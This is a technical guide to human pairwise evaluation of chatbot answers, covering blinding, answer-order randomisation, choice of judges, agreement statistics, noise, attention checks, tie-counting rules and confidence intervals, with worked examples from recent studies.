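Judges who know which answer is new may favour it because they expect an improvement. Blinding means hiding that information. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured the effect of not blinding judges. They took passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. The 556 participants chose which of two passages better matched a style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect.

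| Labels on the passages | Share choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The passages were identical in every condition, so the labels alone changed the result by up to 13.7 points, more than many real improvements would.

Labels can also change whether people notice mistakes. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice merely because it was traditional. Each participant saw the same label on every comment, or no label. People had in fact written all of the comments with AI assistance.

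| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Participants rated the sound comments about the same whatever the label. They rated the fallacious ones about the same with an AI label as with no label, but more leniently when they thought a human had led the writing. The groups that thought so also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically. Evaluators who compare AI answers with human-written ones should therefore be especially careful to hide the source.

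When both answers come from AI, a label such as "latest version" could bias judges. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 162 people each worked with one of six models after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. Before using the model, people who had read an overstated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, even though the description made no difference to the quality of the work.

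The experiment is better evidence for hiding model names than for the researchers' conclusion that the preferences behind public leaderboards reflect expectations at least as much as the models. It doesn't establish that conclusion, because participants rated one named model, while arena visitors compare two anonymous ones.

Removing the labels may not hide which model wrote an answer, because models sometimes identify themselves. Chatbot Arena discards votes when this happens. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 64 unreleased models on the site by asking questions such as "Who are you?"

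Style can also reveal which system wrote an answer. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference. Human judges are unlikely to match that, but someone who reads hundreds of pairs may notice that one version always ends with a question. Giving each judge fewer pairs makes this less likely. Rewriting the answers to disguise their style usually doesn't make sense, because the style may be part of the change being tested.

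Refusals can also reveal which version wrote an answer, if judges know that one version refuses more often. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. An evaluator should report pairs that contain a refusal separately, since a few extra refusals can hide an improvement elsewhere.

An evaluator can test the blinding by asking judges at the end to guess which answers were new. Judges can be right more than 50% of the time without recognising anything. If they assume that the better answer is the new one, and the new answers win 70% of the time, they will guess correctly 70% of the time. Accuracy well above the win rate is more suspicious, as are comments such as "this one always uses bullet points".

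### Randomising the order

Some judges may favour the answer on the left, or the one they read last. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, judges chose the second answer more often, by 5.1 percentage points. The researchers couldn't tell whether position caused this or stronger models had written more of the second answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a judge, chose it more than 60% of the time.

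The effect of answer order on people seems small, but it is easy to remove. Suppose the new answers deserve to win 60% of comparisons, and being shown second adds three points. They will win 63% if they always come second and 57% if they always come first. If they come second in half the comparisons, the effects cancel and the win rate is 60%. A program should choose the order at random for each pair, or assign each order to exactly half the pairs.

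Randomising which answer appears on the left can't recover votes from judges who ignore the answers. If a fifth of votes come from judges who always click on the left, those votes will split evenly between new answers and originals, and a true win rate of 60% will come out as 58%.

The simplest check for a position effect is to count how often the left answer wins. If the order is random and 1,000 votes pick a winner, a left-side win rate from about 47% to 53% is consistent with no effect. An evaluator can also show some pairs twice with the sides swapped. *PARIKSHA* did this with 10% of comparisons, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

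When a verdict changes after the answers swap sides, the judge may have changed their mind. The evaluator should therefore count the pairs on which a judge chose the left side both times and those on which a judge chose the right side both times. If the two counts are similar, the judges are probably just inconsistent. If one is much larger, the judges favor that side. The problem can be severe with model judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models chose the same side both times on 24 to 53% of pairs when they had to pick a winner.

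### Time, search and longer conversations

How much time and help judges should have depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A quick read without research is closer to how many people use a chatbot, while a careful check is closer to what they would prefer if they knew the facts. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time were better at evaluating relevance and trustworthiness. Among them, those who could use an AI model throughout scored 34% on trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those with no access. Letting judges use an AI assistant may therefore make them less careful, and the assistant may make the same mistakes as the system under test.

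Access to a search engine or the original documents is easier to justify, especially for factual questions. Judges in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) classified sentences as factual or not, and the researchers encouraged them to search online when unsure. Even so, 25 of their 120 responses were "unable to decide", sometimes because the sentence made no factual claim. If an evaluator offers an "unable to decide" button, it should be separate from the tie button, because a judge who can't tell which answer is better hasn't necessarily found them equally good.

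Judges who see only a single exchange can also miss problems that appear later in a conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's answer at the end of a conversation with the same model's answer to an equivalent single prompt. If the conversational answers win less than half the time, the model is getting worse as the conversation goes on. A change to a model could therefore improve its first answers but harm later ones.

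To test this, an evaluator can give both versions the same earlier conversation and compare only their next replies, as Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues did with the simulated justices. However, this doesn't show how a version's own earlier mistakes affect its later replies. Judges can see those effects by holding a full conversation with each version, but the two conversations will soon diverge, and part of the result will depend on what the judge asked. *InterMT* (2025) collects judgements of both individual turns and whole conversations.

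### A sample instruction for judges

The following wording suits a test of everyday chatbot answers. For specialist work, judges should have a longer time limit and the relevant documents.

| What the judge reads | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Read the prompt and both answers in full before you choose." | Judges who skim are more likely to vote on length or layout. |
| "We have put the answers in random order. Please don't try to work out where they came from." | Judges have no reason to favour a side, and the text doesn't mention a new version. |
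| "You may use a search engine, but not an AI assistant. Take up to ten minutes." | Every judge has the same help, and nobody passes the decision to a model. |
| "If you had written this prompt, which answer would you rather have received? A, B or no preference." | The question asks for an overall preference from the user's point of view, and judges who see no difference don't have to guess. |
| "If you chose one, is it slightly better or much better?" | The evaluator learns how strong the preference is without changing the win rate. |
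| "Is answer A good enough to use? Is answer B?" | Judges can reject both answers and still say which is better. |
| "Did you find a factual error in either answer? If so, copy the sentence and say what is wrong." | Having to point to an error makes it harder for a general impression to pass as a judgement of accuracy. |
| At the end of the session: "Did anything suggest which answers came from the same system? If so, what?" | The replies can reveal a failure of blinding, and asking any earlier would encourage judges to look for clues. |

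## Choosing judges and measuring their agreement

Judges who follow the same instructions can choose different answers, so a win rate depends partly on who they are. Evaluators usually recruit crowdworkers (people who do short online tasks for pay), experts in the subject, or the system's own users.

| Judges | What they can detect | Cost | Whom they represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Unclear writing, unsuitable tone, ignored requests and obvious mistakes | About $14 to $15 an hour in two recent studies | People who sign up for online tasks and pass the evaluator's filters |
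| Experts | Technical errors, missing steps and poor craft | $7.50 a comparison in a study of fiction | Their profession |
| Users judging answers to their own prompts | Whether the answer gives them what they wanted | Nothing in a public arena, otherwise much like crowdworkers | The system's users, or at least those who vote |

Crowdworkers can also be the users who asked the questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study of 87 crowdworkers who judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal facts, such as the participant's job and recent activities, and the other did not. When the model was told to use these facts where relevant, participants preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one in 41.9%. When it was encouraged to use them whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

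An outsider can see that an answer mentions the asker's job but can't tell whether the asker wanted it mentioned. Model judges with access to the same facts chose the personalised answers substantially more often than the participants did, which suggests that outsiders may overrate personalisation. The researchers didn't test human outsiders, who might do better.

### When experts and general readers disagree

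Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, hired 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes. The writers and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose the better-written passage from unlabelled pairs, each containing one human and one AI passage. Writers did not judge their own work, and judges could not choose a tie.

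| Source of the AI passage | AI win rate among trained writers | AI win rate among general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Models with instructions and sample passages | 27% | 57% |
| A model further trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The top row is converted from the paper's odds ratios, 0.13 for the writers and 1.82 for the general readers. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which equals the square of the odds of an AI win. For the writers, the square root of 0.13 gives odds of 0.36, or an AI win rate of 27%. They therefore preferred the human passages by a little under three to one, although the paper describes "six- to eight-fold preferences".

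Even so, the two groups disagree about which side wins. Three writers and 19 general readers judged each pair in the top row, so pooling the votes would give the AI passages a win rate of 53%, which matches neither group's rate. An evaluator with two kinds of judge should report each group's win rate separately.

The writers were less likely to choose passages that AI-detection software flagged, and clichés explained part of this effect. General readers showed no such aversion, perhaps because they missed what the writers noticed or didn't mind it. After the further training, the software flagged only 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%, and the writers came to prefer them too. This is evidence that the writers were judging the prose and not just siding with fellow writers.

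Which group's judgment to trust depends on the purpose. A literary magazine should give more weight to the writers, while an app that writes stories for the public should give more weight to the general readers. The writers earned $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality and the general readers earned about $15 an hour, so one expert comparison cost as much as half an hour of a general reader's time.

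### Disagreement that leaves the ranking unchanged

Fiction may be an extreme case. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six chatbot models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, and with only two judges in a group, a disagreement leaves no majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, usually because one group called a tie. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Both groups' votes still ranked the six models in the same order.

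Jha found the same pattern in MT-Bench, another collection of chatbot comparisons, which were judged by the benchmark's creators and a group of outside experts. The two groups gave different verdicts in 30.5% of 246 comparable cases and picked opposite winners in 8.5%. The ranking of six models was again the same with either group's verdicts.

Random mistakes by judges could produce a figure close to 9.2%, so it doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If every judge in both groups picks the better answer 82% of the time, makes mistakes independently and never calls a tie, the groups will name opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where both are unanimous. To measure how much the type of judge matters, an evaluator would also need to compare two panels of crowdworkers with each other, or two panels of experts. MultiPref has too few judges per pair for that.

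#### The effect of the tie-breaking rule

To use all 10,461 comparisons, Jha needed a rule for what to record when the two judges in a group disagreed. The table compares four such rules with leaving out the pairs on which the judges disagreed.

| What to record when a group splits | Groups' verdicts differ | Groups name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (leave the pair out) | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
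| A tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A if either judge chose it, otherwise B | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B if either judge chose it, otherwise a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A if either judge chose it, otherwise a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The share of opposite winners on the same votes ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule. The third rule can record opposite winners even when three of the four judges agree. If one expert chooses A while the other expert and both crowdworkers choose B, the rule records A for the experts and B for the crowdworkers.

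Only the last rule changes the ranking. Verdicts in MultiPref favour B over A by 1.78 to 1, and this rule discards B whenever a group splits. Jha treats the result as an artefact because the mirror-image rule does not change the ranking. An evaluator comparing new answers with originals can avoid the problem by counting every vote separately or recording a split as a tie, since both methods treat the two sides equally.

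#### Why a longer ranking would change

Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the lower one gains more on the higher one than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the gaps between neighbours in the six-model ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha calculated that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, but they kept their order.

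With more models in the same range of win rates, the gaps shrink and a swap becomes more likely.

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes rank |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

These percentages are rough because they assume evenly spaced models. Jha checked them by resampling the real data, which also gave 28% for six models. That match is partly a coincidence, because the real models were unevenly spaced, and the same arithmetic applied to their actual gaps gives a chance of about 60%. The general point still holds, because models that are closer together need a smaller shift to swap places.

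When a test covers only one change, the effect of switching judges matters only through the win rate, because there is no ranking of several systems to alter. A shift of two or three points can turn a 51% win rate into a loss, but not a 60% win rate. In the fiction study, changing the judges moved the win rate by 30 points, so the shift on a new task may not be small.

The choice of human judges also affects how good a model judge looks. All three model judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Researchers who report that a model judge agrees with humans should therefore specify who those humans were.

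### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one side wins most of the votes. If two judges each choose the new answer on 80% of pairs and the original on the other 20%, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, so a raw agreement of 74% is only six percentage points above chance.

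| | Second judge chooses new | Second judge chooses original |
|---|---|---|
| First judge chooses new | 67% | 13% |
| First judge chooses original | 13% | 7% |

If their choices were unrelated, both would choose the new answer on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and the original on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would agree on 68% of pairs by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

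kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19.

If each judge had chosen the new answer on half the pairs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% would give a kappa of 0.48.

The 80% win rate can be right even when kappa is low. Both judges favour the new answers equally often, but they mostly disagree about which pairs are the exceptions. The developer can reasonably conclude that people similar to these judges prefer the new version. Reading the 20% of pairs where one judge preferred the original is a poor way to find out what got worse, because the other judge would choose a largely different 20%.

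Judges can also largely agree about which passages are better when the overall vote is fairly close. In the fiction study, the trained writers preferred the AI passages only 58% of the time after the further training, but their kappa was 0.67.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha works for any number of judges, even if each one sees only some of the pairs. For example, in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had 288 people choose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Two people judging the same pair agreed 56% of the time and disagreed 44% of the time. When both options get similar numbers of votes, judges would disagree about 50% of the time by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.12.

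Both measures have versions that give partial credit when judges nearly agree, such as when one votes "slightly better" and another votes "much better". These versions can give quite different values for the same votes, so an evaluator should say which one they used.

Alpha can also be low when people rarely disagree, if most items fall into one category. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, independently classified texts from 14 political-science studies. On one task, their raw agreement was 90% but alpha was 0.37, because few texts belonged to the category they were looking for. An evaluator should report raw agreement, a chance-corrected measure such as alpha, and the share of votes for each side, so that readers can tell whether a low alpha reflects frequent disagreement or lopsided votes.

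### How much judges agree

Agreement varies widely between tasks. GDPval's professionals, for instance, agreed 71% of the time. The table gives some other recent results.

| Task | Judges | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better-written passage, before further training (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | General readers | – | kappa 0.08 |
| The same passages | Trained writers | – | kappa 0.41 |
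| Choosing the more persuasive argument (Bamberger and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | 56% | alpha 0.12 |
| Comparing chatbot answers in MultiPref (Jha) | Two experts per pair | 50%, with ties as a third option | – |
| Rating empathy on 21 questions (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*) | Three experts | – | alpha 0.29 to 0.78 |
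| Classifying political texts, 14 tasks (Nakamura and colleagues) | Three PhD students | 53% to 99% | alpha −0.02 to 0.87 |

The last two rows show how much agreement depends on the question, though they don't involve choosing between answers. Kumar and colleagues collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts agreed well on visible behaviour, such as whether a reply gave practical advice (kappa 0.77), but much less on whether a reply showed an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29).

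Crowdworkers were less reliable than experts, and they didn't do consistently better on the questions that experts found clear. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between the experts' agreement with each other and their agreement with the crowdworkers was only 0.17. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model judge, the correlation was 0.67. Hiring experts can therefore help a lot when a question is clear, but it won't make judgments on a vague question reliable.

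Clearer instructions can improve agreement between judges. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks with fuller definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and agreement between the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since they had written the new instructions themselves and were classifying the same texts again.

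Agreement is also a bad goal on its own. Judges told to choose the shorter answer would agree nearly perfectly, but the win rate would then measure length. When the aim is to learn what people prefer, some disagreement belongs in the results because it reflects real differences in preference.

#### Disagreements about ties

Many disagreements between judges are mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had people compare 120 pairs of AI answers. Alpha was 0.47 among the five judges they kept, but in 63% of the disagreements, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68.

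These judges mostly saw the same differences but had different thresholds for calling them large enough to matter. An evaluator should therefore report separately how often judges pick opposite winners and how often only one calls a tie. If most disagreements involve ties, counting a tie as half a win limits their effect on the win rate, because moving from a tie to a win changes that pair's score by half a point instead of a whole one.

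### The same judge on another day

Judges also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First verdict | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Strong preferences seem to last longer than weak ones, though with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. The inconsistent judgments included changes from a preference to "about the same" as well as reversals. These people were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences, so strangers judging closer pairs probably wouldn't be much more consistent.

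Comparing how often judges repeat their own verdicts with how often they agree with each other helps show where disagreement comes from. If judges repeat 95% of their own verdicts but agree with each other on only 60% of pairs, their tastes are stable but different. The evaluator might then look for groups of judges who want different things. If judges repeat only 65% of their own verdicts, much of the disagreement is noise, and clearer instructions or more time may reduce it. Repeating a verdict doesn't show that it is right, because a judge who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent.

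#### Why the total can be stable

A win rate can be reliable even when the individual verdicts are not. Suppose two panels judge the same 1,000 pairs and pick different winners on 100 of them. If the second panel prefers the new answer in 50 of those pairs and the original in the other 50, both panels have the same win rate. If it prefers the new answer in 30 and the original in 70, its win rate is only four points lower. Random disagreements mostly cancel out, but a difference in taste shifts the win rate in one direction.

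To measure split-half reliability, the evaluator divides the data into random halves, calculates the result for each and measures how closely they match, with 1 as a perfect match. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. For each of 258 conversations, they placed the same advertisement in four positions and had people compare every pair of positions. The split-half reliability of the overall preferences was 0.975 when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it didn't.

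The data contain only one verdict per question on each pair, so the high figures don't measure whether two people would agree on a particular answer. High figures are also easier to get when there are only four positions to compare and people clearly dislike one of them, as they did with advertisements at the front.

Ai and colleagues put different conversations in each half, so the test shows that the result didn't depend on a few unusual conversations. Dividing the judges instead would show whether a result depends on a few unusual judges. Neither test can detect a bias that both halves share.

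An evaluator who needs only the win rate can therefore accept fairly noisy judges. Using the individual verdicts, for example to train a reward model or to find the prompts on which a system got worse, requires much better agreement.

### Repeating a whole evaluation

ReproHum, a project involving many research institutions, examines whether human evaluations of language systems give the same results when other people repeat them. The project had trouble even finding studies it could repeat. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), one of its papers, explains that the obstacles named in its title forced the researchers to rethink their whole approach.

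In the second phase, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, tried to repeat a comparison of how fluently different systems continued a piece of text. They had limited information about the original study and couldn't use the same participants or see the original individual responses. They could not reproduce the results. Their participants were more likely to prefer one of the responses.

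A win rate can change when judges call fewer ties, even if their preferences stay the same. Suppose one group of judges gives the new answers 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties. A second group has the same preferences but guesses a winner in 20 of the tied comparisons. If those guesses split evenly, the new answers get 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties.

| Group | Wins, ties, losses | Win rate (tie = loss) | Win rate (tie = half a win) |
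|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40, 40, 20 | 40% | 60% |
| Second | 50, 20, 30 | 50% | 60% |

The second evaluation seems to contradict the first if ties count as losses, but the two agree exactly if ties count as half a win. To let others check such differences, an evaluator should publish the exact question and buttons shown to judges, how the judges were recruited and paid, the rules for removing judges, and every individual vote. Jha looked at two further collections of human judgements but couldn't use either, because one had only one person judging each conversation and the other had only combined scores.

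### What noise does to a win rate

Suppose the new answer is better on 70% of pairs, and each judge picks the better answer 75% of the time. The new answers win when they are better and the judge is right, or when they are worse and the judge is wrong:

0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60.

The expected win rate is 60%. More generally, if mistakes are equally likely in both directions,

win rate = 50% + (share of pairs where the new answer is better − 50%) × (2 × judge's accuracy − 1).

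Here the lead shrinks from 20 points to 10. Noise of this kind pulls a win rate towards 50% but can't make the worse system win on average. An evaluator therefore needs more comparisons to detect the same improvement. The noise also makes win rates from different studies hard to compare, because careful judges will produce a larger lead than careless ones for the same change.

Nobody knows a judge's accuracy directly, but agreement gives a clue. If two judges are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, they are both right on 56% of pairs and both wrong on 6%, so they agree on about 62%. Working backwards,

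accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If every pair has one better answer and all pairs are equally difficult, the 56% agreement on persuasive arguments corresponds to an accuracy of 67%. If people instead have different tastes, "accuracy" has no clear meaning, and correcting the win rate for noise would be a mistake. A 60% win rate then accurately describes how often a judge of this kind prefers the new answer.

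#### More judges on each pair

A majority vote reduces errors when judges err independently. If three such judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of pairs, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With five such judges, it is right 84% of the time.

Having several judges vote on each pair is useful when each verdict matters. If the evaluator wants only the overall win rate and has plenty of prompts, one vote on each of 300 pairs is usually better than three votes on each of 100. The single votes are noisier, but they cover more prompts, and the noise mostly averages out. To measure agreement, the evaluator still needs several judges on a smaller set of pairs.

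Adding judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. If the worse answer is longer on 20% of pairs, and every judge picks the longer answer, a panel of any size will get those pairs wrong. If most judges are mistaken about a particular kind of answer, adding more makes the result worse. When three judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35% of the time. For a technical error that few laypeople would notice, one expert may be more useful than a large crowd.

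### Checking that judges do the work

An attention check is a question that anyone paying attention should get right. Ai and colleagues included one with a verifiable answer. A pairwise test can include a pair in which one answer clearly responds to a different prompt.

One check isn't enough, because someone who clicks at random will pass it half the time. If there are six checks and judges may fail one, a guesser passes 11% of the time, while a careful judge who gets each check right 95% of the time passes 97% of the time. Requiring a perfect score would keep out more guessers, but also about a quarter of the careful judges.

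Chakrabarty and colleagues also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Judges had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers looked for explanations that were generic, off-topic or inconsistent with the vote. Requiring explanations takes longer, but the reasons help the evaluator interpret the win rate. Repeating pairs with the sides swapped, which tests for a position effect, can also expose judges who click at random.

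These filters can remove a lot of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements, or 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. A few judges who click at random or always click on the left pull the win rate only slightly towards 50%, but they do more harm to measures of agreement and to tests of small improvements.

Removing judges because they disagree with the others is riskier. A judge who disagrees may be careless or may have a less common but legitimate preference, and dropping them will raise agreement either way. Casu and colleagues dropped one of their six judges, whose agreement with the rest was 0.49, while the other five averaged 0.56 among themselves. They also checked one of their main comparisons against all six judges, and the same model judge came first. An evaluator should set the exclusion rules before seeing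 the votes and report the win rate with and without the excluded judges.

#### Judges who use AI

A crowdworker can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The evaluator then pays for human judgement but measures the preferences of a model, possibly the same one that wrote the answers. Attention checks and written explanations may not reveal this, because a chatbot can pass the checks and write a sensible explanation. Judges who use the same chatbot may also agree with one another more than honest judges would.

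Some studies try to prevent or detect this. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the written explanations through AI-detection software and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them. Judges can still get around these measures by photographing the screen, or by taking the verdict from a chatbot and writing the explanation themselves. Detection software can also miss AI writing, as it did with nearly all of the specially trained model's fiction.

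For a small but important evaluation, the evaluator can supervise the judges in person or over a video call. In a larger one, the evaluator can supervise a random sample of judges and compare the win rate from their votes with the win rate from everyone else's. A clear difference would be a reason to distrust the unsupervised votes, though some of it could come from people taking more care when watched.

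## Turning votes into a win rate with an error margin

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained a small language model to answer open-ended requests better, then compared it with the original model. They took 50 prompts from each of three public test sets and showed judges both models' answers, unlabelled and in random order. One judge gave the trained model 77 wins, 58 ties and 15 losses. That judge clearly preferred the trained model's answers, but its win rate could be 51%, 71%, 84% or 90%, depending on how ties are treated.

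### Four ways to count a tie

In the formulas below, W, T and L are the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and N is their total.

| Ties count as | Formula | Win rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | W / N | 77 / 150 = 51% | How often did the judge prefer the new answer? |
| Half a win | (W + T/2) / N | 106 / 150 = 71% | How often would the new answer win if a coin toss settled every tie? |
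| Nothing (left out) | W / (W + L) | 77 / 92 = 84% | When the judge had a preference, how often was it for the new answer? |
| Wins | (W + T) / N | 135 / 150 = 90% | How often was the new answer at least as good? |

A win rate of 50% means "no difference" only under the two middle rules. If the judge had still declared 58 ties but split the other votes evenly, 46 to 46, the win rate would be 31% with ties counted as losses and 69% with ties counted as wins. Readers who compared those figures with 50% would wrongly conclude that the training had made the answers worse in the first case and better in the second.

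Two other people and four AI models judged the same 150 pairs.

| Judge | Wins, ties, losses | Ties as losses | Ties as half | Ties left out | Ties as wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 77, 58, 15 | 51% | 71% | 84% | 90% |
| Second person | 82, 51, 17 | 55% | 72% | 83% | 89% |
| Third person | 68, 70, 12 | 45% | 69% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90, 38, 22 | 60% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88, 40, 22 | 59% | 72% | 80% | 85% |
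| GLM-4.7 | 85, 40, 25 | 57% | 70% | 77% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93, 35, 22 | 62% | 74% | 81% | 85% |

The third person called the most ties. That gives the trained model its lowest win rate in the table when ties count as losses and its highest when they count as wins. Counting ties as half a win brings all seven judges within five points of each other, which makes it the best default for testing a change. (The models' ties include some conflicting verdicts, since each model judged every pair in both orders and a reversal counted as a tie.)

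Counting ties as wins makes sense when the new work would replace the old at a lower price. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to compare AI work with professionals' work on GDPval tasks, and estimated the value of each task from the professional's hours and the typical wage for the job. The AI earned the full value for a tie, because its work could replace the professional's, and nothing for a loss. For an update to a system already in use, a tie gives no reason to switch. Counting ties as wins can also put both sides above 50%. With 30 wins, 45 ties and 25 losses, the new answers have a win rate of 75%, and the originals would have 70% under the same rule.

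The evaluator also needs a rule for "both bad" votes. Ties made up 18.7% of the arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, and votes rejecting both answers were nearly as common. In the courtroom study by Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 72 wins, 25 ties, 31 losses and 24 pairs marked bad. The researchers kept the bad pairs in the total but gave neither side credit, so the win rate was 47% counting ties as losses and 56% counting them as half-wins. With ties as half-wins and the same number of bad pairs, a simulator that won as often as it lost would have scored only 42%. Leaving out the bad pairs raises the 56% to 66%.

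### The standard error

Another 150 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different win rate. The standard error estimates the typical size of that chance variation. To calculate it with ties as half a win, score each pair 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. If w and t are the shares of wins and ties, the average score is the win rate:

m = w + t/2.

The variance, which measures how widely the scores spread, is the average squared score minus the square of the average. A win squared is 1 and a tie squared is ¼, so

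variance = w + t/4 − m².

The standard error of an average is the square root of the variance divided by the number of pairs. For the first judge, w is 0.513, t is 0.387 and m is 0.707:

standard error = √((0.513 + 0.097 − 0.499) / 150) = 0.027, or 2.7 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the win rate, from 65% to 76% here. The usual formula for a percentage, √(m(1 − m)/N), gives a standard error of 3.7 points. This is too large because the formula treats every pair as scoring 0 or 1, while ties score closer to the average.

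This method fails when a sample is small or almost entirely one-sided. If the new answers win all 20 comparisons, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. A Wilson interval, which suits such samples when there are no ties, runs from 84% to 100%.

#### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. A computer draws 150 pairs at random from the original 150, putting each one back before the next draw, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the win rate of this new sample, then repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these win rates form the interval. For the first judge, the interval would be close to the 65% to 76% from the formula. The bootstrap is more useful for results that have no simple formula for the error margin, such as the rankings of several systems.

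#### The sign test

The sign test calculates how likely a split at least as lopsided as the observed one would be if the judge had no preference for either version. Each vote that picks a winner would then be a coin toss. With ten such votes, the chance of a split of 9 to 1 or more, in either direction, is 22 in 1,024, or about 2%. For a split of 77 to 15, the chance is less than one in ten billion.

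The test ignores ties, so it can't show whether an improvement is large enough to matter. If judges prefer the new answer in 9 pairs, prefer the original in 1 and rate the other 990 as ties, the result is significant at the usual 5% level, but the win rate is only 50.4% when each tie counts as half a win.

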